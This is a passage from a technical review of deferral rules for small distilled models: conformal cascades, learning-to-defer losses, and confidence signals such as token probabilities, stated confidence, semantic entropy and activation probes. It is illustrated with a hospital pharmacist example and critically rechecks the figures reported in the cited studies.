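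A low score therefore means strong support. Options that score at or below a threshold $\hat{q}$ form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the small model gives that answer. Otherwise the question goes to the larger model, which repeats the procedure with its own threshold. If the last model in the cascade doesn't narrow the set to one option either, it gives its most frequent answer.

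Conformal prediction sets the threshold using $n$ questions with known answers. It records the score of the right answer to each question, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of misses. With 200 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 181st score. If a new question resembles the 200, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds whether or not the vote shares are calibrated.

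In an example from Dou and colleagues, option A gets 10 of the 16 votes, B gets 4, and C and D get 1 each. Each option's score is one minus its share of the votes, so A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.75. If the threshold is 0.5, only A passes and the small model answers. If it is 0.8, B passes too and the small model defers. When the correct answer often gets few votes during calibration, the threshold is higher and the model defers more.

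Dou and colleagues claim that the guarantees for the separate models combine into one for the whole cascade. The argument is short. When a model gives the only option in its set, it can be wrong only if the set missed the right answer, which happens on at most a share $\alpha$ of all questions. With $K$ models, the total is at most

$$P(\text{wrong, from a single-option set}) \le K\alpha.$$

The bound is sound, but it is an average over all questions, including the deferred ones, so it doesn't limit the error rate among the answers a model keeps. On a set of medical exam questions, the smaller of two Llama models kept 22% of the questions at $\alpha = 0.1$. Under the theorem, wrong answers on 10% of all questions could all fall within that 22%, making about 45% of the kept answers wrong. Misses tend to collect among the kept questions because a set with one option is more likely to leave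 out the correct answer than a set with four.

The error rate among kept answers would be at most $\alpha$ if each model's prediction sets missed the correct answer at a rate of at most $\alpha$ on the questions it keeps. Dou and colleagues assume this condition and acknowledge that conformal prediction doesn't guarantee it. They couldn't test it directly because their records don't separate misses by model. Over all questions, the miss rate at $\alpha = 0.1$ reached 13.8% in the worst case, which is above $\alpha$ but below the 20% limit guaranteed for two models.

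The bound also does not cover the answers a cascade gives when its last model still has several options. On graduate-level science questions, the Llama cascade had a miss rate of zero at $\alpha = 0.1$, but its best accuracy at any setting was 35.3%, so at least 64.7% of its answers were wrong. The miss rate can be this low because a set of candidate answers that includes nearly every option rarely leaves out the correct one. The small model deferred all of these questions, and most of the final answers must have come without any guarantee.

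Dou and colleagues compared their method with simpler deferral rules on 18 question sets and four model families. Their method was more accurate in 49 of the 72 combinations, by at least one percentage point in 24 of those, and less accurate in 17. These figures are weak evidence for the deferral rule because both the new method and the simpler rules used whichever setting scored best on the test questions, and the new method had 15 settings to choose from while the simpler rules had 12. In four of the six combinations with the largest gains, the small model deferred every question at $\alpha = 0.1$.

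In those cases the cascade should reproduce the larger model's majority vote, because the most frequent answer always has the lowest score. But on one set of exam questions, the cascade deferred every question and scored 45.7%, while the larger model's majority vote scored 51.0%. Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rule that selects the final answer. As they describe it, though, that rule could differ from a majority vote only in ties, so something else in the implementation is probably responsible.

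The bound is still useful to a hospital that wants to limit total harm, because a single model's $\alpha$ controls the share of all questions on which the student gives a wrong answer. But a nurse deciding whether to trust an answer the student kept needs the error rate among kept answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure bounds that rate, and since it requires only a ranking, the hospital could run it on the same vote shares.

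A distilled student can also be judged by whether it agrees with the system it imitates. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), a small model keeps an input when its decision aligns with the large model's prediction and passes on the rest. The answers it keeps are then about as reliable as the large model's own. If both models miss a drug interaction, they still count as agreeing.

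### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee that relies on checked answers assumes that the student's future questions will resemble the ones used to set the rule. Geifman and El-Yaniv require both sets of questions to be independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. If a hospital sets its cutoff using questions from adult wards and then opens a children's ward, neither condition holds, and the promised error rate no longer applies. Chow's rule has a similar requirement, because confidence that is accurate on familiar questions may not be accurate on others.

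El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy is a partial exception. If the true rule is among the candidates, then whenever all the candidates give the same answer, that answer is correct wherever the question comes from, and unfamiliar questions only lead to more deferrals.

The amplification loop can break this assumption even if the hospital's patients never change. Each round produces a new student whose confidence behaves differently, and the amplified system uses it on harder questions than the last student faced. A cutoff chosen for one student may therefore not suit the next, so each round needs newly checked answers to the questions its student will receive. Even then, the guarantees hold only on average. If 1% of questions concern newborns, the student could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 2% error target, so Dou and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for subgroups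 when the stakes are high.

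## Deferring when the stronger system would do better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral, but the pharmacist answers some questions much better than others. A better rule compares the student with the pharmacist on each question.

### The two-model rule

Let $p_S(x)$ be the probability that the student answers question $x$ correctly and $p_A(x)$ the same probability for the stronger system. A wrong answer again costs 1, and a deferral costs $c$. Keeping the question costs $1 - p_S(x)$ on average. Deferring it costs $1 - p_A(x) + c$, because the stronger system can be wrong too. The student should therefore defer when

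$$p_A(x) - p_S(x) > c.$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other deferral rule has a lower expected loss for two fixed models.

When $c = 0.05$, deferring reduces the expected loss only if the pharmacist's accuracy is more than five percentage points above the student's. For example, if the student is right 60% of the time on one kind of question and the pharmacist 62%, the student should keep those questions. If the student is right 80% of the time on a second kind and the pharmacist 99%, the student should defer. A rule that defers whenever the student's confidence is below 70% makes the opposite choice for both kinds. With 100 questions of each kind, the two-model rule leads to a total loss of 46: 40 errors on the first kind, then 1 error on the second plus 5 for the 100 deferrals. The 70% cutoff leads to a loss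 of 63.

Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because the student is more confident on the questions worth deferring, so any cutoff that defers them also defers the others. The best cutoff here defers every question, for a loss of 49.

The loss from a wrong deferral decision is the distance between $p_A(x) - p_S(x)$ and $c$, which is 0.03 for a question of the first kind and 0.14 for one of the second. Rough estimates of the two probabilities are therefore good enough for close calls, because a mistake there loses little. If the pharmacist has time for only 100 questions a week, the hospital should rank all questions by $p_A(x) - p_S(x)$ and defer the top 100, leaving out any that deferral would not help.

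### Learning where the expert is strong

The hospital knows neither probability, so it has to learn the rule from past cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named this problem learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment, but it should still answer those cases if the doctor is even less accurate on them. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

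Madras and his colleagues therefore trained the model to reduce the errors of the whole system. The loss is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the doctor's loss on the cases it defers. The doctor is a fixed black box, so only the model adapts. They also showed that if the doctor's loss is the same on every case, the problem reduces to an older one in which every deferral carries the same penalty.

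If every error counts as 1, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = P(\text{keep, student wrong}) + P(\text{defer, expert wrong}).$$

This quantity changes in jumps as answers flip from wrong to right, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, but its minimum may correspond to the wrong rule. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found this flaw in the earlier loss.

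Their replacement needs three things for each training question: the question $x$, the correct answer $y$, and the answer $m$ that the expert gave. The student produces a score for every possible answer and one extra score for deferring, written $\perp$. The softmax formula turns these scores into positive numbers $q$ that add up to 1. The loss on one question is

$$\ell = -\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_\perp,$$

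where $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, training only raises the score of the correct answer. When the expert was right, it also raises the score for deferring, and the two compete. In use, the student defers if $q_\perp$ is at least as large as the $q$ of every answer.

To see why this works, set the derivatives of the average loss to zero. At the minimum,

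$$q_y = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 + p_A(x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{p_A(x)}{1 + p_A(x)}.$$

The denominators are equal, so the student defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the student's best answer. On the second kind of question above, the student's best answer gets $0.80/1.99 \approx 0.40$ and deferring gets $0.99/1.99 \approx 0.50$. This version has no penalty for deferring itself, but Mozannar and Sontag also give a general form with a separate penalty for each action.

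A hospital that wants to set its own $c$ needs to know how much better the pharmacist is, which requires an estimate of $p_A$. Rearranging the formula for $q_\perp$ gives $p_A = q_\perp/(1-q_\perp)$. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that this estimate exceeds 1 whenever $q_\perp$ is above one half, and that training does not prevent this. They tested the estimate on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten categories and 20% of the time on the rest. For 39.4% of the test images, the estimated probability that the expert was right was above 1. Even after they lowered those values to 1, the expected calibration error was 7.58%.

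The new loss trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each possible answer, plus one that predicts whether the expert will be right. That prediction is always between 0 and 1, and its calibration error was 3.01%. The new loss has the same theoretical guarantee as the old one, and its accuracy was similar or higher on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. It looks like the better choice for a hospital with a real cost per deferral.

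### A student that cannot learn everything

Both losses share a guarantee called consistency. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, define it to mean that if training minimizes the surrogate loss, it also minimizes the original loss. They note that this holds only in the limit of infinite data. The guarantee also assumes that the student can represent any function, which a distilled student cannot do.

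Limited capacity is also the main reason to train the student and the deferral rule together. Suppose patients fall into two groups, and the pharmacist is always right about the larger one. The student can only separate "halve the dose" from "full dose" with a straight line. A student trained alone has to fit that line to both groups and may fit neither. Training it with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the pharmacist and fit its line to the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag use a case like this to show why separately trained confidence scores can fail. Ordinary distillation has the same weakness, since it uses the student's capacity on common questions even if the pharmacist would handle them.

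However, Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that earlier consistent losses can fail to find a good linear student and deferral rule even when some such pair makes no errors, as *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts. Much of the theory since then concerns a separate property called realizable consistency, which means that minimising the loss finds an error-free pair if one exists among the models the student could become. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the property to several experts and notes that the earlier losses lacked it even for one. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) proves a related kind of bound for a loss with unequal costs. The bound applies to a specified class of models and doesn't require infinite data.

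These results fit a distilled student better than plain consistency does, but they still rely on the strong assumption that an error-free pair exists. A student and a pharmacist who both miss the same drug interaction can't form such a pair.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the answer probabilities and each expert's chance of being right separately, instead of making them compete within one softmax. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) considers what extra information the chosen expert should receive. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers cases where the available experts change over time, as when pharmacists change shifts.

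Rayan and Tewari introduce a way to defer only part of an answer. In one version, the student hands over single words or word fragments as it writes. In the other, it picks a point after which the expert finishes the answer. On news summaries and route-planning problems, both versions balanced cost and accuracy better than deferring whole answers. A hospital's student could similarly draft a note about an antibiotic and leave only the dose to the pharmacist.

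All of these methods require data on when the expert was wrong, which the amplification loop does not normally provide. The student's training answers come from the amplified system, so if the hospital used them as the correct answers $y$, the amplified system would appear to be right every time. Then $p_A$ would be 1 for every question, and the two-model rule would reduce to Chow's rule, with "right" meaning "agrees with the amplified system". To learn where the pharmacist is weak, the hospital needs evidence from elsewhere, such as patient outcomes or a review by a panel of specialists.

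### When the student's confidence is enough

In practice, simple confidence cutoffs often do as well as more complicated rules. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that a cutoff can match the two-model rule at every deferral rate if sorting questions by the student's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by $p_S - p_A$. The simplest case is a stronger system that is equally accurate on every question. Because the cutoff is applied to the student's stated confidence, that confidence must also rank questions well by the student's true chance of being right.

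They then tested three situations in which the two orders differ, using pairs of image classifiers.

In the first, a small network trained on all the ImageNet categories deferred to a larger specialist trained on every dog picture but only a small share of the others. When that share was 2% or 4%, a confidence cutoff sent the specialist many non-dog pictures, which it handled badly. A rule that compared the two models' confidence sent it mostly dogs and was clearly more accurate. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, the comparison was little better than the cutoff.

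The second situation was label noise. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 categories out of 100. Both networks then did about equally badly on those categories. The first network's low confidence was accurate, but using it to decide when to defer wasted deferrals on images that the second network could not classify either.

The third was a shift between training and use. Some categories had 500 training images each and others only 50, while the test set had the same number of images from every category. The larger network's advantage was concentrated in the rare categories. The first model's confidence, learned from the unbalanced training data, did not reflect that advantage well.

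Comparing the two models' confidence requires running both on every input, which saves no computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a very small third network to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's output alone. In one version, the target was $+1$ when only the second model was right, $-1$ when only the first was, and 0 otherwise. Rules learned this way beat the confidence cutoff in all three situations.

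Learned rules also have weaknesses. When the specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and the third network fitted its training data well but did poorly on new images. If nothing in the first model's output helps to predict the second model's errors, the best estimate of those errors is a constant, and the learned rule becomes a confidence cutoff again.

The hospital's amplified system probably lies between these cases. The pharmacist is better than the new student at almost everything, which favours a simple cutoff. But they also make some of the same mistakes, and the questions where this happens resemble the noisy categories, except that the student may be confident about them.

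Deferring can improve accuracy even when the second model is weaker overall. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on detecting five kinds of false or inconsistent statements. The most accurate model judged each text first and passed its least confident cases to the other two. On three of the five kinds, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on texts with and without the error) by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points over the strongest model alone. Accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of its cases, then fell as it deferred more. On violated instructions, the gain was only 0.7 points, and on contradictions within a text, the best setting deferred nothing. The weaker models helped only where they did better on the cases that the strongest one found difficult.

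### Predicting errors and predicting benefit

A signal can be good at finding the student's errors but poor at finding the questions that the stronger system would answer correctly. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, separate three things a signal might predict:

1. The small model is wrong and the large model is right, so deferring fixes the answer.
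2. The small model is wrong.
3. The large model is right.

A deferral rule needs the first, but a signal based only on the small model's behaviour can directly measure only the second. It can predict the first and third indirectly, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

Difficulty does not translate simply into benefit, however, as Pishehvar and colleagues illustrate:

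| Difficulty | Small model | Large model | Does deferring fix the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | right | right | no |
| Medium | wrong | right | yes |
| High | wrong | wrong | no |

Deferring to the stronger system helps most on questions of medium difficulty. A rule that sends the hardest questions first will start with the ones that neither model can answer.

Their main experiment used 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and two Gemma models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The signal was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, here across ten samples. The small model got 93 questions right and the large one 121. The reported rates imply that both were right on 71 questions, only the small model on 22, only the large one on 50, and neither on 107. So even a perfect detector of the small model's 157 errors would send the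 large model 107 questions that it also got wrong.

Pishehvar and colleagues compared the signal with a simple measure of difficulty, the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. The AUROCs were as follows, with the third target reversed so that a high score should mean the large model is wrong:

| What the signal should predict | Semantic entropy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring fixes the answer | 0.734 | 0.522 |
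| The small model is wrong | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| The large model is wrong | 0.639 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy was good at finding the small model's errors, much better than a difficulty measure taken from the solution itself, but it was no better than that measure at predicting the large model's errors. On 150 other GSM8K questions, its AUROC for the small model's errors was almost the same, at 0.863. For the questions that deferring would fix, the AUROC fell to 0.648, and its margin of error overlapped with the difficulty measure's. The evidence that semantic entropy can identify the questions that deferring would fix is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can find the small model's errors.

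Even so, deferring the 56% of questions on which the small model had the highest entropy raised accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for deferring the same number at random and 48.4% for sending everything to the large model. The reported rates imply that these deferrals corrected about 45 answers and made about 6 correct ones wrong. The 56% rate was the best of those tried on the same questions, so the 52.8% accuracy is probably slightly optimistic. Deferring this way was also more expensive than always using the large model, because it required drawing ten samples for every question.

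The 0.522 for difficulty is weak evidence that deferring helps most on questions of medium difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues also scored each question by how often deferring had fixed other questions of similar difficulty. That method should detect a peak if there is one, yet it scored 0.499. They acknowledge that they have no verified case of the correction producing a large gain on this target. A likely reason is that the number of solution lines is a poor measure of how hard a question is for these models.

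### A strong score that difficulty explained

Pishehvar and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar score on program-generated arithmetic problems. In two runs on the same 96 problems, semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers per question, predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867. But the difficulty of these problems depends on the number of digits and operations, which a short text-matching script can extract from the question. Difficulty alone scored 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling gave no clear advantage over the script.

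The two runs differed by 0.037 only because the small model produced different samples, so Pishehvar and colleagues treat gaps below about 0.04 as noise. Smaller tests were even less reliable. A pilot on 15 problems gave an AUROC of 0.929 for detecting errors, but in a later run on 100 problems, no signal predicted which answers deferral would fix.

The same difficulty effect explains a second promising result. For each new question, Pishehvar and colleagues looked up the most similar past questions and checked how the large model had done on those, instead of sampling answers. On the arithmetic problems, this predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. Before trying the method on GSM8K, they noticed that similar arithmetic questions almost always had the same difficulty, so the method was in effect looking up difficulty. On GSM8K, where questions that look alike can need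 very different numbers of steps, the AUROC was 0.518, close to chance, as they had expected.

Even the direction of a signal can change between sets of questions. The probability the small model gave its own words was a weak but useful sign of its errors on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.647. On the arithmetic problems, the AUROC was about 0.43, so the model tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong.

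### When there is little to gain

Pishehvar and colleagues recommend checking first how much accuracy a perfect deferral rule could add over sending everything to the large model. That margin equals the share of questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. It was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on the arithmetic problems.

This check matters if the aim is to beat the large model's accuracy. The hospital mainly wants to save the pharmacist's time, which deferral can do even when the margin is small. In the first arithmetic run, the small model got 37 of the 96 problems right and the large one got 63. A perfect deferral rule would have sent only 28 problems to the large model and got 65 right.

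In a small preliminary sample from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects, the problem was instead that neither model could answer most of the questions. The large model answered 28% correctly and the small one 12%, and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong, so both failed on the remaining 72%. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that deferral was the wrong remedy and stopped the experiment there. Deferral could not have helped with the 72%, which need a source of information that neither model has. But it could still have fixed the 16% that only the large model answered correctly, if a signal could have distinguished them from the questions that neither model could answer.

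A signal trained on both models' results might do this better. In a related project, Pishehvar and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to predict directly which answers deferral would fix. On another set of arithmetic problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.733 for semantic entropy. But the test set had only 26 problems, and accuracy after deferral rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, a difference of one problem. They don't report how the probe compares with difficulty, so it too may have learned mainly to recognise hard arithmetic.

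## How a language model can signal doubt

When a student picks from a fixed list of answers, its confidence score can be the probability it assigns to its choice. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers mostly take its confidence score from one of four sources: the probabilities of those tokens, a confidence level stated in the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or a classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

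### Token probabilities

A model computes a probability for each token it writes, given the question $x$ and the text so far. The probability of an answer with $n$ tokens is the product of these, which is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

This signal requires no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But commercial providers don't always release them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's interface does not offer them and that OpenAI's offers them for GPT only when reasoning is switched off.

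The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer 0.006. A cutoff on this score could defer the long answer and keep the short one even if both were right. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found this bias in French-to-English translations by FLAN-T5, a family of Google models. Long translations did tend to be somewhat worse, often because the model had started repeating itself, but the sum deferred them too readily. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens overcorrected and deferred too many short translations. Early tokens were usually harder to predict than later ones, which probably lowered the averages of short outputs.

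Averaging can also hide doubt about one important token. Suppose a student model writes a 50-token note about an antibiotic and gives every token a probability of 0.99 except the dose, which gets 0.10. The length-adjusted probability of the note is still about 0.95, but the lowest token probability would reveal the problem. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the token probabilities and tried the values at several points in the order, including the minimum. The minimum caught repetition and unreadable characters well, but no single point worked best on every task.

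They trained a small network to predict, from several of these values along with the sum and the average, whether the larger model would improve on the smaller one's answer. They scored each rule by the area under its curve of quality against deferral rate. On trivia questions, the sum did 13% worse than deferring at random, the average 4% better and the trained network 15% better. On questions in Swahili, the sum was the best of these rules, about 10% better than random, and the average was 5% worse. The trained network was the most consistent across 17 datasets. The length problem comes from multiplying probabilities, so it affects newer models as well as the older FLAN-T5 family.

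Token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right. "Halve the dose" and "give half the usual dose" are the same advice, but they split the probability between them, so a student can give each sentence a low score even when it puts most of its probability on that advice.

### Stated confidence

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This adds only a few tokens and needs no access to the model's internals. Early results were poor. Burleigh cites a study in which stated confidence never reached an AUROC of 0.63, even with GPT-4, but also cites later work in which several 2025 models exceeded 0.7.

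Burleigh tested the signal at Khan Academy on 1,200 conversations in which a chatbot asked high-school students to explain their reasoning on four mathematics problems. For each conversation, a model judged whether the student had met one or two criteria, which gave 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three experts also made each decision, and their majority view counted as correct. The small model wrote a short justification, then its judgment, then a number from 0 to 100 in answer to "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?"

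Three small models each deferred to a larger model from the same company. Burleigh tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose the cheapest one that kept the cascade within 0.02 of the larger model's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts, corrected for chance. If no cutoff met this target, he chose the one with the highest kappa.

| Small and large model | AUROC | Distinct confidence values | Kappa: small | Kappa: large | Kappa: cascade | Deferral rate | Cost saving |
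|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.802 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 13% | 81% |

The Claude and GPT cascades met the target, and neither was measurably worse than its large model. No cutoff did this for the Gemini pair. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to 1. The highest cutoff, 0.99, deferred 13% of decisions. The confidence values for the other 87% were too close together for any cutoff to separate them usefully.

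Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal decides whether a cascade works. His own figures suggest, more narrowly, that a coarse signal limits the choice of how much to defer. With Flash-Lite, there was no setting between deferring 13% of decisions and deferring nearly all of them. Its few lower confidence values still identified hard decisions, with a kappa of 0.250 on the ones it deferred and 0.828 on the ones it kept. The Gemini cascade closed about 61% of the gap between its small and large models, compared with about 53% for the Claude cascade. But the Claude cutoff was the cheapest that met the target, and a higher one could probably have closed more.

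Burleigh attributes the GPT pair's high deferral rate to underconfidence in the small model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a lower cutoff would correct for confidence that is uniformly too low. GPT-5.4 nano also ranked its answers by confidence less accurately than Haiku did, and it trailed its large model by a wider margin, so it had more errors to pass on.

All three small models were less confident on the 10% of decisions where the experts disagreed. Haiku's average confidence was 0.833 on these and 0.909 on the rest. This suggests that the confidence scores reflect real difficulty, although the scores and the experts' disagreement could both depend on something superficial, such as the length of the conversation. Burleigh used one wording of the confidence question and four mathematics problems, so a hospital would need to test its own student model on its own questions.

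### Agreement among repeated answers

If a student gives different answers when asked the same question several times, it is probably unsure. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The student answers $N$ times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A separate step groups the answers by meaning, so that "halve the dose" and "give half the usual dose" count as one. If $q_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

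$$H = -\sum_{c} q_c \log_2 q_c.$$

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example with a model of half a billion parameters that had to choose the best ending for a short passage. Its five answers were D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, so

$$H = -(0.4 \log_2 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2 \log_2 0.2) \approx 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 \text{ bits}.$$

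Five identical answers would give 0 bits, and five different answers would give 2.32 bits. The cutoff was 1.34 bits, so the rule deferred the question to a model with 3 billion parameters, which correctly answered B.

Semantic entropy avoids the problems of length and wording, but it multiplies the compute needed to run the student by the number of samples. It also depends on grouping the answers correctly by meaning. Multiple-choice answers are easy to group by letter, but written advice needs a method that can group notes by the dose they recommend, even when notes with the same dose are worded differently or notes with different doses are nearly identical.

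A more basic weakness of entropy is that it measures how stable an answer is rather than whether it is correct. A student that gives the same wrong dose five times has an entropy of 0, as does one that gives the right dose five times. Asking several differently trained students might expose the error, but asking the same one again does not.

Mudgal found that semantic entropy failed to flag errors by Gemma3-1B, a small Google model. On five sets of questions, the model was right between 40% and 65% of the time, yet its semantic entropy was near zero because it consistently repeated its wrong answers. The deferral rule therefore never passed a question to the stronger model. But in Pishehvar and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, semantic entropy was good at finding the errors of a Gemma model of the same size. Written-out solutions may give the samples more room to differ than single-letter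 answers do, in which case the failure depends on the type of question as well as the model.

The study's main claim is about token entropy, which is calculated by applying the same formula to the probabilities of the possible next tokens and averaging the result over the answer. Mudgal tested seven pairs of models on five sets of questions. In 32 of the 35 combinations, the small model's token entropy was below 0.01 bits whether its answer was right or wrong, which would make it useless for deferral. Semantic entropy varied, and deferring based on it raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

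There are several reasons to doubt these results:

- The 35 combinations involve only four small models, because one of them appears in three pairs and another in two.
- Each combination has only 20 to 50 questions. One model scored 70% on a set of two-way questions in one pair and 40% on the same set in another, before any deferral.
- Some scores are far below chance. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters got 0% on the two-way questions, and still got 0% when the rule could defer to a larger Llama. On 20 such questions, guessing would give that result about once in a million attempts. The software that extracted the answers probably misread them.
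- The results table doesn't give the larger model's accuracy alone. Some of the gain may come simply from using a better model, or one whose answers the software could read.

The two entropy measures also contradict each other. In the example above, Mudgal reports a token entropy of 0.000 bits for the answer D, so the model put almost all its probability on D. The sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, so the model should answer D every time, but the five samples contained four different letters. Either one of the measurements is wrong or they come from different settings, so the claim that small models' token probabilities carry no information is unproven.

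The Gemma3-1B result is somewhat more credible because that model's scores were all at or above chance. But it comes from one model tested on a few small sets of questions, so it shows that consistent errors can occur but not how common they are.

### Classifiers on internal activations

Between the question and the answer, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe trained on these can estimate whether the model will be right. In its simplest form the probe takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ from the model's last layer, multiplies them by learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

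$$\kappa(x) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained such probes on 10,000 trivia questions, labelled by whether the model had answered them correctly. One version used the activations at the last token of the question, and another used those at the end of the answer. Neither was consistently better in their tests. A hospital might prefer the first version, because the student could then defer a question without writing an answer.

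Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, since it only takes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already produced. But the hospital needs access to the student's activations and a supply of checked answers. It would also have to train a new probe in each round of the amplification loop, because each new student's activations differ.

Questions the model could answer and questions it could not overlapped heavily near the probe's boundary between them, a region An and colleagues call the gray zone. Some questions there have misleading labels, for example because the model guessed correctly or wrote a correct answer in the wrong format. The team kept only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, then trained the model to answer those on one side and say "I don't know" to those on the other. Compared with training on unfiltered questions, this raised Llama 3 8B's combined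 score for answering known questions and declining unknown ones from 74.4 to 77.1, and from 25.4 to 30.7 on a harder set of obscure facts. A hospital can also filter its training data this way, but when nurses ask gray-zone questions, it must either defer them all or accept more errors.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also make all four signals less reliable. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess earns the same reward whether it is confident or hesitant. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even though its accuracy improved.

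Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

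$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The best confidence is therefore $q = p$, which earns an average reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For a dose with a 70% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40.

Not every scoring rule has this second property. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Adding the reward for correctness prevents this with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalties. Under the logarithmic score with the added reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score about $-0.19$ on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, would score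 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so the model had reason to be unsure. They compared several signals on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on:

| Signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
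|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, scoring-rule reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

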